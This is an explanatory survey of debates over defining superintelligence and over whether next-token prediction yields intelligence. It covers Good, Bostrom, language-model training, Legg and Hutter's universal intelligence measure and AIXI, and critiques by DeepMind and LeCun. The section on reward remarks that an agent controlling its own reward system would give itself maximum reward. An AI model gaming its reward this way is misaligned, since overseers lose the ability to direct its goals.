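# Whether superintelligence is a coherent concept, and whether intelligence can be reduced to next-token prediction

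## What the two questions ask

Superintelligence is a hypothetical system that far exceeds humans at virtually all cognitive tasks of interest. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), one step below it, would be about as capable as a typical human at most cognitive tasks. Researchers disagree about how near such systems are and what the terms mean. One dispute is over whether "superintelligence" names anything definite, since the field has no accepted definition of intelligence. Another concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Their basic training consists of predicting the next piece of a text, and experts disagree about whether such training could give a machine a general ability to understand and reason.

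### Defining superintelligence

In 1951, Alan Turing warned that if machines came to outthink people, then even if people kept control of them, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled" (quoted in Wilks, 2019). The mathematician I. J. Good, who had been chief statistician in Turing's wartime code-breaking team, defined an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) as one able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design still better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Most of his monograph is about memory, meaning and neural circuitry. He said of intelligence itself only that people sometimes define it as the ability to adapt to new circumstances,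 and he did not include this in his definition of an ultraintelligent machine.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to popularize the word "superintelligence". In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) used it to mean an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted social skills and wisdom among these fields, as well as creativity in science. He left open what such an intellect is made of and whether it is conscious. His best-known definition, in *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014), is an intellect which "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Wikipedia's *Superintelligence* gives the chess program Fritz as an example that does not meet this definition, however well it plays, because chess is only one domain.

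Good and Bostrom both define superintelligence by comparison with human performance, which it must exceed by a wide margin ("far", "greatly") in all fields, or nearly all. Neither definition includes an account of what intelligence is. Defining a skyscraper as a building much taller than its neighbours is similar, but that definition is uncontroversial because everyone measures height the same way, whereas there is no such standard measure of cognitive performance.

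In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) described intelligence as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". His 2014 book describes general intelligence as common sense and an effective ability to learn, reason and plan across a wide range of domains. These descriptions are not obviously equivalent, and *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, an online review of the book, finds three different conceptions of intelligence in it. As Wilks points out, Bostrom concedes that his preliminary definition is vague.

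### What "coherent" can mean

Someone who calls the concept of superintelligence incoherent may be making any of several objections, and a good reply to one may not answer the others.

A coherent concept must at least be free of contradiction. "Round square" fails this test. So does Good's definition, if read literally, because people already reach the ceiling in some intellectual activities. Two competent players of noughts and crosses always draw, so no machine can far surpass a competent human at it. Yudkowsky, in *Superintelligent*, a 2016 entry on the AI Alignment Forum, avoids the problem by requiring a superintelligence to be either optimal (nobody could do better) or strongly superhuman (better than every human by a significant margin) in every cognitive domain. Bostrom's "virtually all" avoids it more loosely, by allowing exceptions. With either change, it is hard to find a contradiction.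 Even *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a forthcoming book chapter that doubts most of the benefits people expect from superintelligence, grants that a system with superlative capacities along every dimension of intelligence, up to some bound, is logically possible.

A more demanding test is definiteness, meaning that two people who knew all the facts about a system could agree on whether it qualifies. Fritz clearly does not. Nor does a company or the scientific community, as Bostrom argued in 1998, since these are not intellects and they do many things worse than a single brain, such as holding a conversation in real time. A harder case is a machine that outdoes every living mathematician and programmer but fails the test that Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed for human-level AI, which is to walk into an unfamiliar house and make coffee. Whether that failure disqualifies it depends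 on whether "cognitive" covers skilled movement, and on whose interests determine the "domains of interest". Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) found in *Unsocial Intelligence* that some published definitions of AGI require physical tasks and others leave them out. Disputed cases at the edge do not ruin a concept ("adult" has them too) unless they include all the systems that people are actually arguing about.

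A term can also be precisely defined without picking out a real property. An athlete's decathlon total is exact, but it doesn't measure a single quality in the athlete that explains the ten results. Psychologists have argued for a century over whether human intelligence is like that. Scores on different mental tests correlate, and a statistical technique called factor analysis extracts from those correlations a single general factor, known as g. One may take g to be a cause, something in people that makes them do well on all the tests, or merely shorthand for the correlations. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call the shorthand reading deflationary, and they report the standard criticism of the causal reading, that many different causal structures could produce the same pattern of scores.

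The difference matters for machines. If a single property lies behind performance, then a machine with more of it should do better at nearly everything. If "intelligence" only sums up a list of scores, a rise in one score is not by itself a reason to expect a rise in the others. Good joked that some whales might be ultraintelligent, because he had read that a whale's brain has about three times as many neurons as a human one. Whales don't meet his own definition, since none has done intellectual work such as proving theorems. The joke depends on the same distinction, because it makes sense only if intelligence is something in the brain that might never show in performance.

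Whether the concept is useful is a further question. Air traffic controllers, insurers and legislators all work with categories that don't match natural divisions in the world, and a concept of superintelligence might similarly help people state forecasts or compare risks. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues discuss one such attempt, a 2023 framework of "levels of AGI", which Morris and colleagues presented as a common language for comparing models and tracking progress. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also argue that such attempts never stay as neutral as they begin, because intelligence is a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "healthy" does. To call behaviour intelligent is partly to approve of it, so whoever draws up the list of tasks has to decide which abilities are worth having.

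### Carnap's way with vague concepts

In the mid-twentieth century, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap faced similar disputes over the word "probability" and proposed a procedure he called explication. It replaces a vague everyday concept (the explicandum) with a more exact one (the explicatum). Because the original concept is vague, the replacement cannot be correct or incorrect, only more or less satisfactory. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, applies explication to intelligence and adopts Carnap's four criteria.

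The first criterion is similarity, which means the new concept must fit most of the cases to which people applied the old one. Chen's example of failure defines intelligence as the time a subject needs to run 100 metres, which is exact but measures something else. Exactness requires rules of use that tie the concept to the rest of science. A dictionary entry that defines intelligence as the ability to understand and learn well fails this criterion, because "understand" is no clearer than "intelligence", and "learn well" may mean different things for a person and for a machine. The concept should also be fruitful, meaning that it lets investigators state many general laws, and as simple as the other criteria allow.

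The criteria can conflict. People once used "fish" for more or less anything that lives in the sea, including whales and seals. Zoologists excluded the mammals, which moved the term away from its old usage but let them say more about the class it named. Carnap's own case was "probability". He found that his rivals used the word for two notions, the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis and the relative frequency of an event in the long run, and he could find no broader concept that covered both. Theorists had been attacking one another's definitions without noticing that they were defining different things. It is an open question whether "intelligence" is more like "fish", one concept that needs narrowing, or more like "probability", two or more concepts under one name, and much of both disputes depends on the answer.

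Explication does not settle every complaint about coherence. Exactness answers the worry that a concept is indefinite, and fruitfulness answers the worry that it is useless, but a satisfactory definition does not show whether intelligence is a real property, as being gold is. Carnap also distinguished concepts that classify from those that compare and those that measure. Saying that a machine "surpasses" people requires only a comparison, but saying that it "far" surpasses them, as Good and Bostrom do, requires some notion of distance, which a ranking alone does not supply. Definitions that put numbers on intelligence, such as universal intelligence, an agent's weighted average performance over all computable environments, would supply it.

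### How a language model works

A language model is an artificial neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give a compact account of how engineers build one. The model works on tokens, units of text that may be whole words or parts of words, from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary that might come next:

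P(next token | previous tokens)

Given "To be or not to", for example, a language model might put most of the probability for the next token on "be". In the transformer, the dominant design, each token starts as a generic list of numbers, and successive layers revise that list using the other tokens in the passage. This lets the network connect a pronoun with the noun it stands for.

Training needs a measure of error, the loss. For each position in the training text, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

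loss = −log P(actual token | previous tokens)

With logarithms to base 2, the loss is measured in bits. A model that gave the actual token a probability of 1/2 incurs a loss of 1 bit. At a probability of 1/100 the loss is about 6.6 bits, and at a probability of 1 it is zero. Good cites the same expression, −log₂ p, as a measure of the information in a proposition whose initial probability is p, so one can read the loss as the amount of information each token provides, given the model's predictions. Losses also add across tokens. If a model gives two successive tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/4, it has given the pair a probability of 1/8, and the losses of 1 and 2 bits sum to the 3 bits that correspond to 1/8. Lowering the total loss on a text is therefore the same as raising the probability the model gives to the whole text.

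The loss does not simply favour the best single guess. Suppose that after the words "the jury found the defendant" the training text goes on with "guilty" four times in five and with "not" one time in five. A model that gives "guilty" a probability of q, and "not" the rest, has an average loss of

−0.8 log₂ q − 0.2 log₂ (1 − q)

which is lowest at q = 0.8, where it comes to about 0.72 bits. A model that put 99 per cent on "guilty" would average about 1.34 bits, because it would pay heavily for each acquittal. So training pushes the model towards the true frequencies, given everything earlier in the passage, and the loss can never reach zero on text that is not fully predictable.

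An optimisation procedure adjusts the weights slightly with each example to reduce the loss. Developers run it over a corpus of text and code that often holds trillions of words. The result is a base model, whose only function is to continue text plausibly. To generate text, the program picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the sequence, feeds the longer sequence back in, and then repeats the process. A base model given a question may well answer it, but it may also produce more questions, since questions often come in lists.

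Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers typically train the model further on example prompts with good responses, and then adjust it to favour responses that human raters ranked higher. They may also use reinforcement learning, in which the model earns reward for outcomes, such as a correct solution to a problem, rather than for matching a given text. The model still assigns a probability to each possible next token and writes one token at a time. In a base model, these probabilities estimate how existing text would continue, and after post-training they also reflect which responses the raters preferred or which outcomes earned reward.

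### What "reduced to next-token prediction" can mean

People who say that intelligence does or does not "reduce to" next-token prediction have at least three different claims in view.

The sufficiency claim is that training a system to predict the next token is enough to produce intelligence. In the strict form, the base model is already intelligent, while in the relaxed form, prediction training produces most of the intelligence and post-training brings it out. The claim does not imply that the resulting system is simple inside, or that intelligence and prediction are the same thing.

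The nothing-more claim is that a trained language model only predicts tokens, so it is a mistake to say that it reasons or understands. Millière and Buckner call the step from the training objective to this conclusion the "redescription fallacy". The claim also requires different evidence from a claim about training in general. Some limits follow from the design and the objective before anyone trains a model, but investigators have to test a particular trained model and look inside it to find out what it does when it produces an answer.

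The identity claim holds that to be intelligent, whether in a brain or a machine, is to predict well. Chen reviews it as one of six leading definitions of intelligence and traces it in part to neuroscience. Knill and Pouget described brains as perceiving by Bayesian inference (revising probabilities as evidence comes in), and Karl Friston extended the idea into a general theory. Chen thinks the definition is the strongest of the six but incomplete, because an accurate forecast doesn't help an agent that cannot act on it. He therefore defines intelligence as the ability both to predict accurately and to benefit from the predictions.

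A person can hold almost any combination of these claims. A neuroscientist might accept that intelligence is prediction but deny that predicting text is enough, because brains predict sights, sounds and the results of their own movements. An engineer might think that next-token training suffices for intelligence and regard the identity claim as idle philosophy. The nothing-more claim belittles language models when made on its own, but not when combined with the identity claim, because "it only predicts" would then be true of people too.

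### Where the disputes meet

Whether superintelligence is a coherent idea and whether prediction can yield intelligence both depend on what counts as intelligence. Each of Chen's six candidate definitions of intelligence changes what a superintelligence would be and what next-token training would have to produce.

| If intelligence is | a superintelligence would | and next-token training would have to yield a system that |
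|---|---|---|
| what IQ tests test | score far above every human on such tests | does well on the tests |
| solving complex problems | solve problems far beyond any human | solves hard problems, by whatever means |
| maximising reward | gain far more reward than a human could | pursues goals effectively |
| adapting to an environment | cope far better with changed circumstances | copes with situations unlike its training text |
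| learning efficiently | master new skills from far less experience | learns new things from little data |
| predicting | forecast far better than any human | predicts the world as well as text |

A single model can pass on one row and fail on the next. Suppose it solves difficult problems after reading trillions of words, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime. The model will impress someone who equates intelligence with solving problems. Someone who equates it with efficient learning may consider that much reading a weakness, and will expect a superintelligence to need less. These two people could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the model is intelligent.

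People can also easily change definitions between the two disputes without noticing. A critic may deny that a language model is intelligent because it lacks understanding, then call a future machine superintelligent based on its performance alone. An enthusiast may call a model intelligent because it predicts well, then assume that a superintelligence, with more of the same ability, would also plan and pursue goals. But prediction is one of three skills in Bostrom's 2012 account of intelligence, and a system could be far better than people at prediction while lagging behind them in the other two.

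## Superintelligence as a high score on a universal scale

Good and Bostrom defined superintelligence as far surpassing human intelligence but gave no scale for measuring how far. The strongest case that the concept is coherent comes from people who have tried to supply one. If a single scale could measure the intelligence of any agent, whether a person, a chess program or a future machine, a superintelligence would be an agent with a very high score, and one could ask how high scores can go.

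Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed such a number in *Universal Intelligence*. They collected informal definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed their common features into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Then they replaced each vague term with mathematics. This is explication in Carnap's sense, with most of the effort going into exactness.

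### From a sentence to a formula

In this framework, an agent is anything that receives signals and sends out others. In each round, the environment sends the agent an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent responds with an action. Legg and Hutter's example is a game in which someone tosses two coins and the player guesses how many heads will come up, keeping the coins if the guess is correct. With fair coins, a player who always guesses one head wins half the rounds, and one who always guesses two wins a quarter. If the coins turn out to be biased, a good player notices and changes the guess. The agent's goal is always to collect reward, but the environment determines what earns it. A tester can therefore set almost any task, from a maze to a game of chess, by choosing the environment.

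A measure of intelligence also needs a definition of success. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round with one that spends 80 rounds exploring, at an average of 0.2, and then earns 1 in every round. After 100 rounds the quick agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds the explorer leads by 936 to 900. Which agent did better depends on how much weight early rewards get, and Legg and Hutter did not want their definition of intelligence to include a parameter for this. They therefore admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so that each environment has its own weighting of early and late rewards. The value of an agent π in an environment μ, written V(π, μ), is the agent's expected total reward there, which lies between 0 and 1.

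The "wide range of environments" consists of every environment of this kind that a computer could in principle simulate, including those that involve chance. Legg and Hutter leave out the rest because many have no finite description and most have little structure an agent could learn. They also point out that no known law of physics is incomputable in this sense, so the real world may well belong to the class.

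There are infinitely many such environments, so their weights can add up to a finite total only if some count for more than others. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler environments, citing Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis consistent with the evidence. IQ tests reward this preference. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone answers 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth. Legg and Hutter regard the preference for the simple rule as part of intelligence, so they want the score to reward it on average.

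They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a very short program can print a zero a trillion times. A record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the record itself will reproduce it. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that specifies the environment μ, and each additional bit halves the environment's weight. An environment with K = 3 counts for 1/8, and one with K = 10 for 1/1,024. An agent's universal intelligence, Υ, is the weighted sum

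Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

with one term for each environment μ in the class. Because the weights are unequal, Legg and Hutter deny that the No Free Lunch theorem, a well-known argument against general intelligence, applies to their measure.

The formula ranks simple agents in the order one would expect. An agent that acts at random does badly in most environments. An agent that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards after which observations does better, because most environments have some regularity it can use. An agent whose table covers the last two rounds does better still, since it can cope with an environment that gives rewards only when the agent alternates between two actions. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, scores below even the agent with the simpler table, because it excels in one fairly complex environment and fails in nearly all the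 others. Legg and Hutter remark that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if someone changed the rules of chess, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reworked it.

### The agent at the top of the scale

Before Hutter and Legg devised the measure, Hutter had described the agent that achieves the formula's maximum score. This agent, which he called AIXI, combines prediction with planning.

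AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about the one it is in. It gives each a starting weight of 2^(−K), so simpler environments start out more likely, and updates the weights by Bayes's rule after each observation. Suppose two environments have K = 1 and K = 3. Their starting weights are 1/2 and 1/8, so the simpler one is four times as likely. If AIXI then observes something that the simpler environment had a 1/8 chance of producing and the more complex one was certain to produce, the odds change from four to one in favour of the simpler environment to two to one against it. This method of prediction is called Solomonoff induction, and it is also relevant to the argument that prediction is enough for intelligence.

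AIXI considers every possible course of events, weighs each by the probability it currently assigns, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. Legg and Hutter illustrate the need for planning with a playground slide. Resting at the bottom gives a small reward in every round. Climbing gives none, but sliding down in the next round gives sixteen times the reward that resting would have given in that round. Even an agent that could predict all these rewards perfectly would have no reason to climb if it looked only one round ahead.

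AIXI gets the highest score because its starting probabilities are the same numbers as the weights in the formula for Υ, so maximising its expected reward also maximises its score. A high score means choosing well on average over many environments, given what one could know, and AIXI can still lose in a particular environment. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays out twenty ten-dollar notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each in turn, handing it over whenever the answer is yes. An intelligent player will have learned to say yes by the thirteenth note. If the man has secretly decided to shoot anyone who says yes to that one, the intelligent player dies, while a player too dim to have noticed the pattern may survive.

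No one knows where people fall on the scale. Legg and Hutter think that a person would find and exploit the structure of very simple environments. But the human brain is specialised for signals from the human senses, and Legg and Hutter accept that people may not score much higher than some learning algorithms. The scale therefore has a top but no known human level, and Good and Bostrom both define superintelligence relative to the human level.

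### The choice of machine

The shortest program for anything depends on the language it is written in. The theory's equivalent of a language is the reference machine, a particular universal Turing machine (an idealised computer that can run any program). Changing the reference machine changes K, and therefore the weights.

A simple example has only three environments and two policies, where a policy is a complete rule for how to act. Policy A does very well in the first environment and badly in the other two, while policy B is middling in the first and does very well in the other two. The environments have complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits on one reference machine, and 1, 3 and 4 bits on another.

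| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | |
| Reward of B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | |
| **Weights for K = 1, 2, 3** | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | |
| Score of A | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.525 |
| Score of B | 0.25 | 0.225 | 0.1125 | 0.5875 |
| **Weights for K = 1, 3, 4** | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/16 | |
| Score of A | 0.45 | 0.025 | 0.0125 | 0.4875 |
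| Score of B | 0.25 | 0.1125 | 0.0563 | 0.419 |

Policy B is more intelligent on one machine and policy A on the other, even though the policies, the environments and everything that happens in them are the same. The only change is that the descriptions of two environments are each one bit longer.

The invariance theorem limits how much Kolmogorov complexity depends on the choice of universal machine. Any universal machine can simulate any other using a fixed translating program, so switching machines changes each K by at most a constant. That constant is harmless for many purposes, but here it appears in an exponent, so a difference of c bits can multiply or divide a weight by up to 2^c. In the toy case, one bit was enough to reverse the ranking.

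*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much the choice of reference machine can distort scores. Hutter is also one of the inventors of the measure. Consider an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever. We can choose a reference machine on which this environment is so simple that it carries 99 per cent of the weight. AIXI, built for the original machine, scores at most 0.01 on the new one, while any policy that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99, however foolish it is afterwards.

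They can also cripple AIXI by changing its starting beliefs. Their "dogmatic prior" makes AIXI nearly certain that the world will behave normally as long as it follows a given policy, but will never reward it again if it departs from that policy even once. AIXI therefore follows the policy unless it comes to expect almost no reward from doing so, and until it departs, it cannot discover that this belief is false. In a task that rewards each correctly predicted bit, a dogmatic AIXI may get only one bit in three right, which is worse than guessing at random. Yet if the machine that defines this prior also supplies the weights for the intelligence score, this AIXI is by definition the most intelligent agent. Any computable policy, including one that does nothing, can therefore score almost the maximum on some machine. The thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a prior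 that stops AIXItl, a computable, cut-down version of AIXI, from taking any action.

The choice of universal Turing machine matters much less for pure prediction. It changes the number of errors that Solomonoff induction makes by at most a constant, because the predictor receives the next item in the sequence whatever it guessed. But an agent that acts sees only the results of its own actions, and a bad prior can keep it from ever trying the alternatives.

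Legg and Hutter had already conceded in 2007 that the ranking of agents can change with the reference machine, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly capable agents as long as the machine was simple. Leike and Hutter agree that their own machines are unnatural, but excluding such machines requires a definition of a natural one, and nobody has been able to give one. Markus Müller tried to find one by looking at how easily universal machines simulate one another, and proved that the calculation has no stable solution. Allowing only machines with short translations to and from some ordinary machine would still require somebody to pick the ordinary machine. Short translations also give less protection than one might expect. For a dogmatic prior that keeps AIXI following a prescribed policy until its expected reward drops below one in a thousand, ten extra bits are enough to run the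 ordinary machine's programs on the bad one, though translation the other way takes more.

If K never differs by more than c bits between two machines, switching machines can change an agent's score by at most a factor of 2^c. An agent that scores more than 4^c times as much as another on one machine therefore also scores higher on the other. With c = 1, this guarantee requires a score more than four times as high, but B's lead in the toy case was about 12 per cent. Scores cannot exceed 1, and many environments give high rewards whatever the agent does, so large ratios will be rare among agents with any competence.

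Some critics reject the weighting itself. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to performance in a wide range of environments but finds no merit in the appeal to Occam's razor. Such a measure still needs some set of weights, and different weights would give different results in the toy case, however they were justified.

### Incomputability and reward

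No program can calculate K for every object, so nobody can compute an agent's universal intelligence exactly. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition doesn't have to serve as a practical test. They compare intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity of any kind, even though no finite set of tests can confirm that a sequence meets this definition. If they had defined it as a sequence that passes a particular list of tests, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter therefore prefer to keep the strong definition and improve the tests.

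A test of universal intelligence would generate environments as random programs, run the agent in each, and weight the results by program length. It would need a computable substitute for K, such as a measure that counts a program's running time as well as its length. Legg and Veness (2011) attempted such a test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. In an older, related test, José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test, people continue letter sequences graded by a computable measure of complexity. The sequence a, d, g, j (the answer is m) has a complexity of 9, and harder items reach 14. Legg and Hutter call people's results intuitively reasonable, but the test covers only sequence prediction, not action.

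AIXI is also incomputable, so nobody will ever build the agent at the top of the scale. But Leike and Hutter prove that computable agents can come arbitrarily close to its score. Their proof uses a look-up table that lists what AIXI would do in every possible situation over its first k rounds, with k large enough that later rewards hardly matter. Nobody has a general method for filling in such a table, so the proof shows that these agents exist but not how to build them. The result still matters for a definition of superintelligence, because it means that scores near the top of the scale are not limited to incomputable agents.

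The reliance on reward is harder to defend. A universe does not come with rewards, and what a person finds rewarding or painful depends on the person. Legg and Hutter accept this, and say that a more accurate model would have a separate goal system that observes the state of the world and rewards the agent accordingly. They say they folded this system into the environment for convenience. They cannot let the agent control it, because the perfect agent would then give itself the maximum reward, as a person might by taking drugs. They chose reward because many agents cannot understand instructions. A psychologist testing a rat has to show it the goal by feeding it for the right behaviour, and someone testing an unfamiliar machine may have to do something similar.

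The reply leaves in place the assumption that an intelligent agent will pursue whatever goal the tester sets. Leike and Hutter describe an agent that minimises expected reward, which they call AIXI's "twin sister". It has the lowest possible universal intelligence, yet it predicts and plans exactly as well as AIXI, and an engineer could turn it into AIXI by reversing the sign of the reward. The two are equals if intelligence is the capacity for prediction and planning, but they sit at opposite ends of the scale if it is success at an assigned task. Legg and Hutter chose success deliberately. They argue that if an agent never applied its intelligence to any objective, nobody could observe that intelligence and it would make no practical difference. But the twin's abilities are observable, and they could have serious practical effects on anyone who got in its way.

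### Google DeepMind's use of the scale

Legg and Hutter both co-wrote *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that places three kinds of system on a single continuum of universal intelligence. The report defines AGI as a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and ASI (artificial superintelligence) as a system with superhuman abilities across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest. Universal AI, meaning AIXI, is the theoretical end point, which ever stronger systems can approach but never reach.

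They say explicitly that they do not use the score literally. They set no threshold for AGI or ASI and calculate no scores for actual systems. The scale gives them an ordering and a maximum, and they describe everything in between informally. They also warn that AIXI is a learning procedure, so it should be compared with the method that trains a language model, not with the finished model. A specialised system may beat AIXI on any particular set of tests, because AIXI's guaranteed advantage appears only as the set grows broader.

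The weights are a further reason for caution. Suppose that a full description of chess takes 1,000 bits. Perfect play then adds at most 2^(−1000) to an agent's score, a decimal point followed by about 300 zeros before the first nonzero digit. Medicine and engineering would take far more bits to describe. An agent could surpass every human in the fields Bostrom had in mind and barely raise its score, unless the same abilities also helped it in simpler worlds. Genewein and colleagues mention that the measure could be restricted to tasks of present and future human interest, or weighted towards them. A strict restriction would invalidate many of the theorems about AIXI, and someone would have to judge which tasks matter, which the universal scale had seemed to avoid.

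Their working standard for superintelligence is therefore a comparison with people. An ASI must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and knowledge available in 2010. That amounts to hundreds of thousands of years of expert labour, about what an entire specialised research field or a large corporation could provide. The date keeps the standard fixed, since people with better tools can do more. In the extreme case, they could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it for the answer, which experts limited to 2010 technology could not do in ten years.

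The bar could instead be human obsolescence, the point at which people have nothing to add to what machines can do without them. This would avoid both the fixed date and the imaginary experts. But if people kept a single speciality, a machine that far outperformed them at everything else would stay below the bar, and any new tool that made people useful again would raise the bar. The fixed comparison has the advantage that a machine's rating does not depend on what happens to everyone else.

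This standard is higher than Bostrom's. A machine that beat every individual at everything but lost to a well-run corporation would be superintelligent by his definition but would not be an ASI. Genewein and colleagues also allow a single ASI to consist of millions of copies of a program working in parallel, whereas Bostrom's 1998 definition excluded collectives such as companies. Because their standard is above what large groups can do, they don't have to decide whether a system is an individual or a collective.

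Genewein and colleagues argue that such a system would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful. It could not send information faster than light or compute without using energy. It would have to wait for experiments to finish where no simulation is accurate enough, which may be true of living organisms and whole economies. Its measurements would have finite precision, which would limit what it could predict or control. Some problems would need more computation than any machine could supply, though approximate answers are often good enough. No general method can solve others, such as deciding for every program whether it will ever stop. These limits are firm, but they leave open most of what people want to know about a superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that these limits don't determine whether one could cure ageing or restore the pre-industrial climate.

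### Which kinds of coherence the scale secures

Freedom from contradiction is the easiest of the four to grant. Once someone fixes the reference machine, every agent has a definite score and the scores have a maximum, so the idea of an agent that scores higher than any human contains no contradiction. Superintelligence also doesn't have to mean omniscience, which would be easier to call incoherent, since even AIXI starts in ignorance and can be unlucky. However, AIXI is incomputable, so it does not belong to the class of environments it reasons about. It cannot represent itself, or another AIXI, as part of the world. Meulemans and colleagues extended the theory in 2025 to deal with both problems.

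The formula can compare any two agents, but only after someone chooses a machine, and the theory doesn't determine which one. The distance between two agents, which Good's and Bostrom's definitions also need, depends on that choice too. Leike and Hutter describe a machine on which no agent scores between 0.001 and 0.999, so two agents with close scores on an ordinary machine could score at opposite ends of the scale on that one. The DeepMind comparison with experts of 2010 avoids the formula and classifies extreme cases clearly, but nobody can carry it out, and "virtually all tasks" is as open-ended as in Bostrom's definition.

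The scale is useful for theory. It has given researchers an upper limit on how quickly any system could learn from data, and a precise account of what an ideal agent would have to do. It is little help in comparing two chatbots or writing a law about dangerous models. Genewein and colleagues' informal definitions serve those purposes, and one could adopt them without accepting the formula.

The scale is no evidence that intelligence is a single real property. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in some. For any agent, however stupid, one can construct an environment that rewards exactly what it does and punishes everything else. The ranking of agents therefore depends on the weights given to the environments, much as the ranking of decathletes depends on the points that officials assign to each event. One underlying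 ability may still account for most success in the environments people care about, but that is an empirical question the formula can't settle, because it would give every agent a score either way.

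## The case that no intelligence is general

If no agent does best in every environment, "general" may not describe any intelligence. Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer and Turing Award winner, thinks it doesn't. While still at Meta, he avoided the term AGI because, as he said in a talk transcribed in the Language Log post *AMI not AGI?*, "human intelligence is actually quite specialized". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), which LeCun co-authored, makes the full case.

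### Human ability as a specialism

People who call human intelligence general usually mean that an ordinary educated adult can do many different things, or that humanity can train its members for any task, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. Goldfeder and colleagues consider both claims circular, because anyone who defines generality by what people can do will conclude that people are general.

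Goldfeder and colleagues base their own account on evolution, which made people good at what their ancestors needed to survive. Walking across a cluttered room feels easy to people and chess feels hard, but the reverse is true for computers, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. They infer that people confuse tasks that evolution prepared them for with tasks that are simple in themselves.

Goldfeder and colleagues' main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever. Ordinary chess programs, which are no longer particularly difficult to write, can beat him. The paper concludes that Carlsen "is not objectively good at chess", only good for a human. LeCun blamed memory in a podcast, saying that a brain cannot keep track of enough branching sequences of moves, as The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports. He told an audience in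 India in February 2026 that people can imagine only the problems they can understand, according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*. On this view, that is why nobody notices such limits.

The chess example shows that human ability has limits, and that the best human performance can be far from the best possible. It doesn't show that people cannot see those limits, since they know they lose to computers at chess and wrote the programs that beat them. A real blind spot would be a kind of problem that nobody could conceive of, so nobody can give an example of one.

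### Three tests for a definition

Goldfeder and colleagues require a definition of AGI to be feasible (something could in principle meet it), consistent (if it claims generality, it must really be general) and assessable (there must be a clear way to measure progress). They examine seven published definitions and conclude that none meets all three requirements.

Goldfeder and colleagues call Legg and Hutter's definition infeasible because no system with finite resources could do well in every computable environment. In their view, most of the other definitions fail on consistency. Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has described AGI as able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". They reject this as not general, since it covers only human tasks and apparently leaves out physical ones. They say OpenAI's definition, systems that "outperform humans at most economically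 valuable work", fails on assessability because testers would need an ever-growing list of jobs. Their table also lists the same wording under Morris and colleagues, but there it fails on consistency. They say that some definitions fail in several ways and that they list only one failure for each.

Calling Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence infeasible confuses a measure with a target. Their scale gives even a poor agent a score, just as we can measure people's height even though nobody can be infinitely tall.

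The consistency test depends on reading "general" as "universal", but the word is weaker in ordinary English. A hospital can be called general without treating every disease. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the objection that they are arguing about a word, and reply that words matter when they name the goal of a whole field. They add that the belief in human generality has led researchers to the overly modest goal of copying people. That may be a good reason to retire the term, but it does not make the definitions self-contradictory.

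Their replacement is Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). An SAI can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks outside the human range. It doesn't need to have all these skills at once. The proposed metric is how fast it acquires new ones. Goldfeder and colleagues say their definition is closest to François Chollet's, which equates intelligence with efficiency in acquiring skills, except that they won't call the result general.

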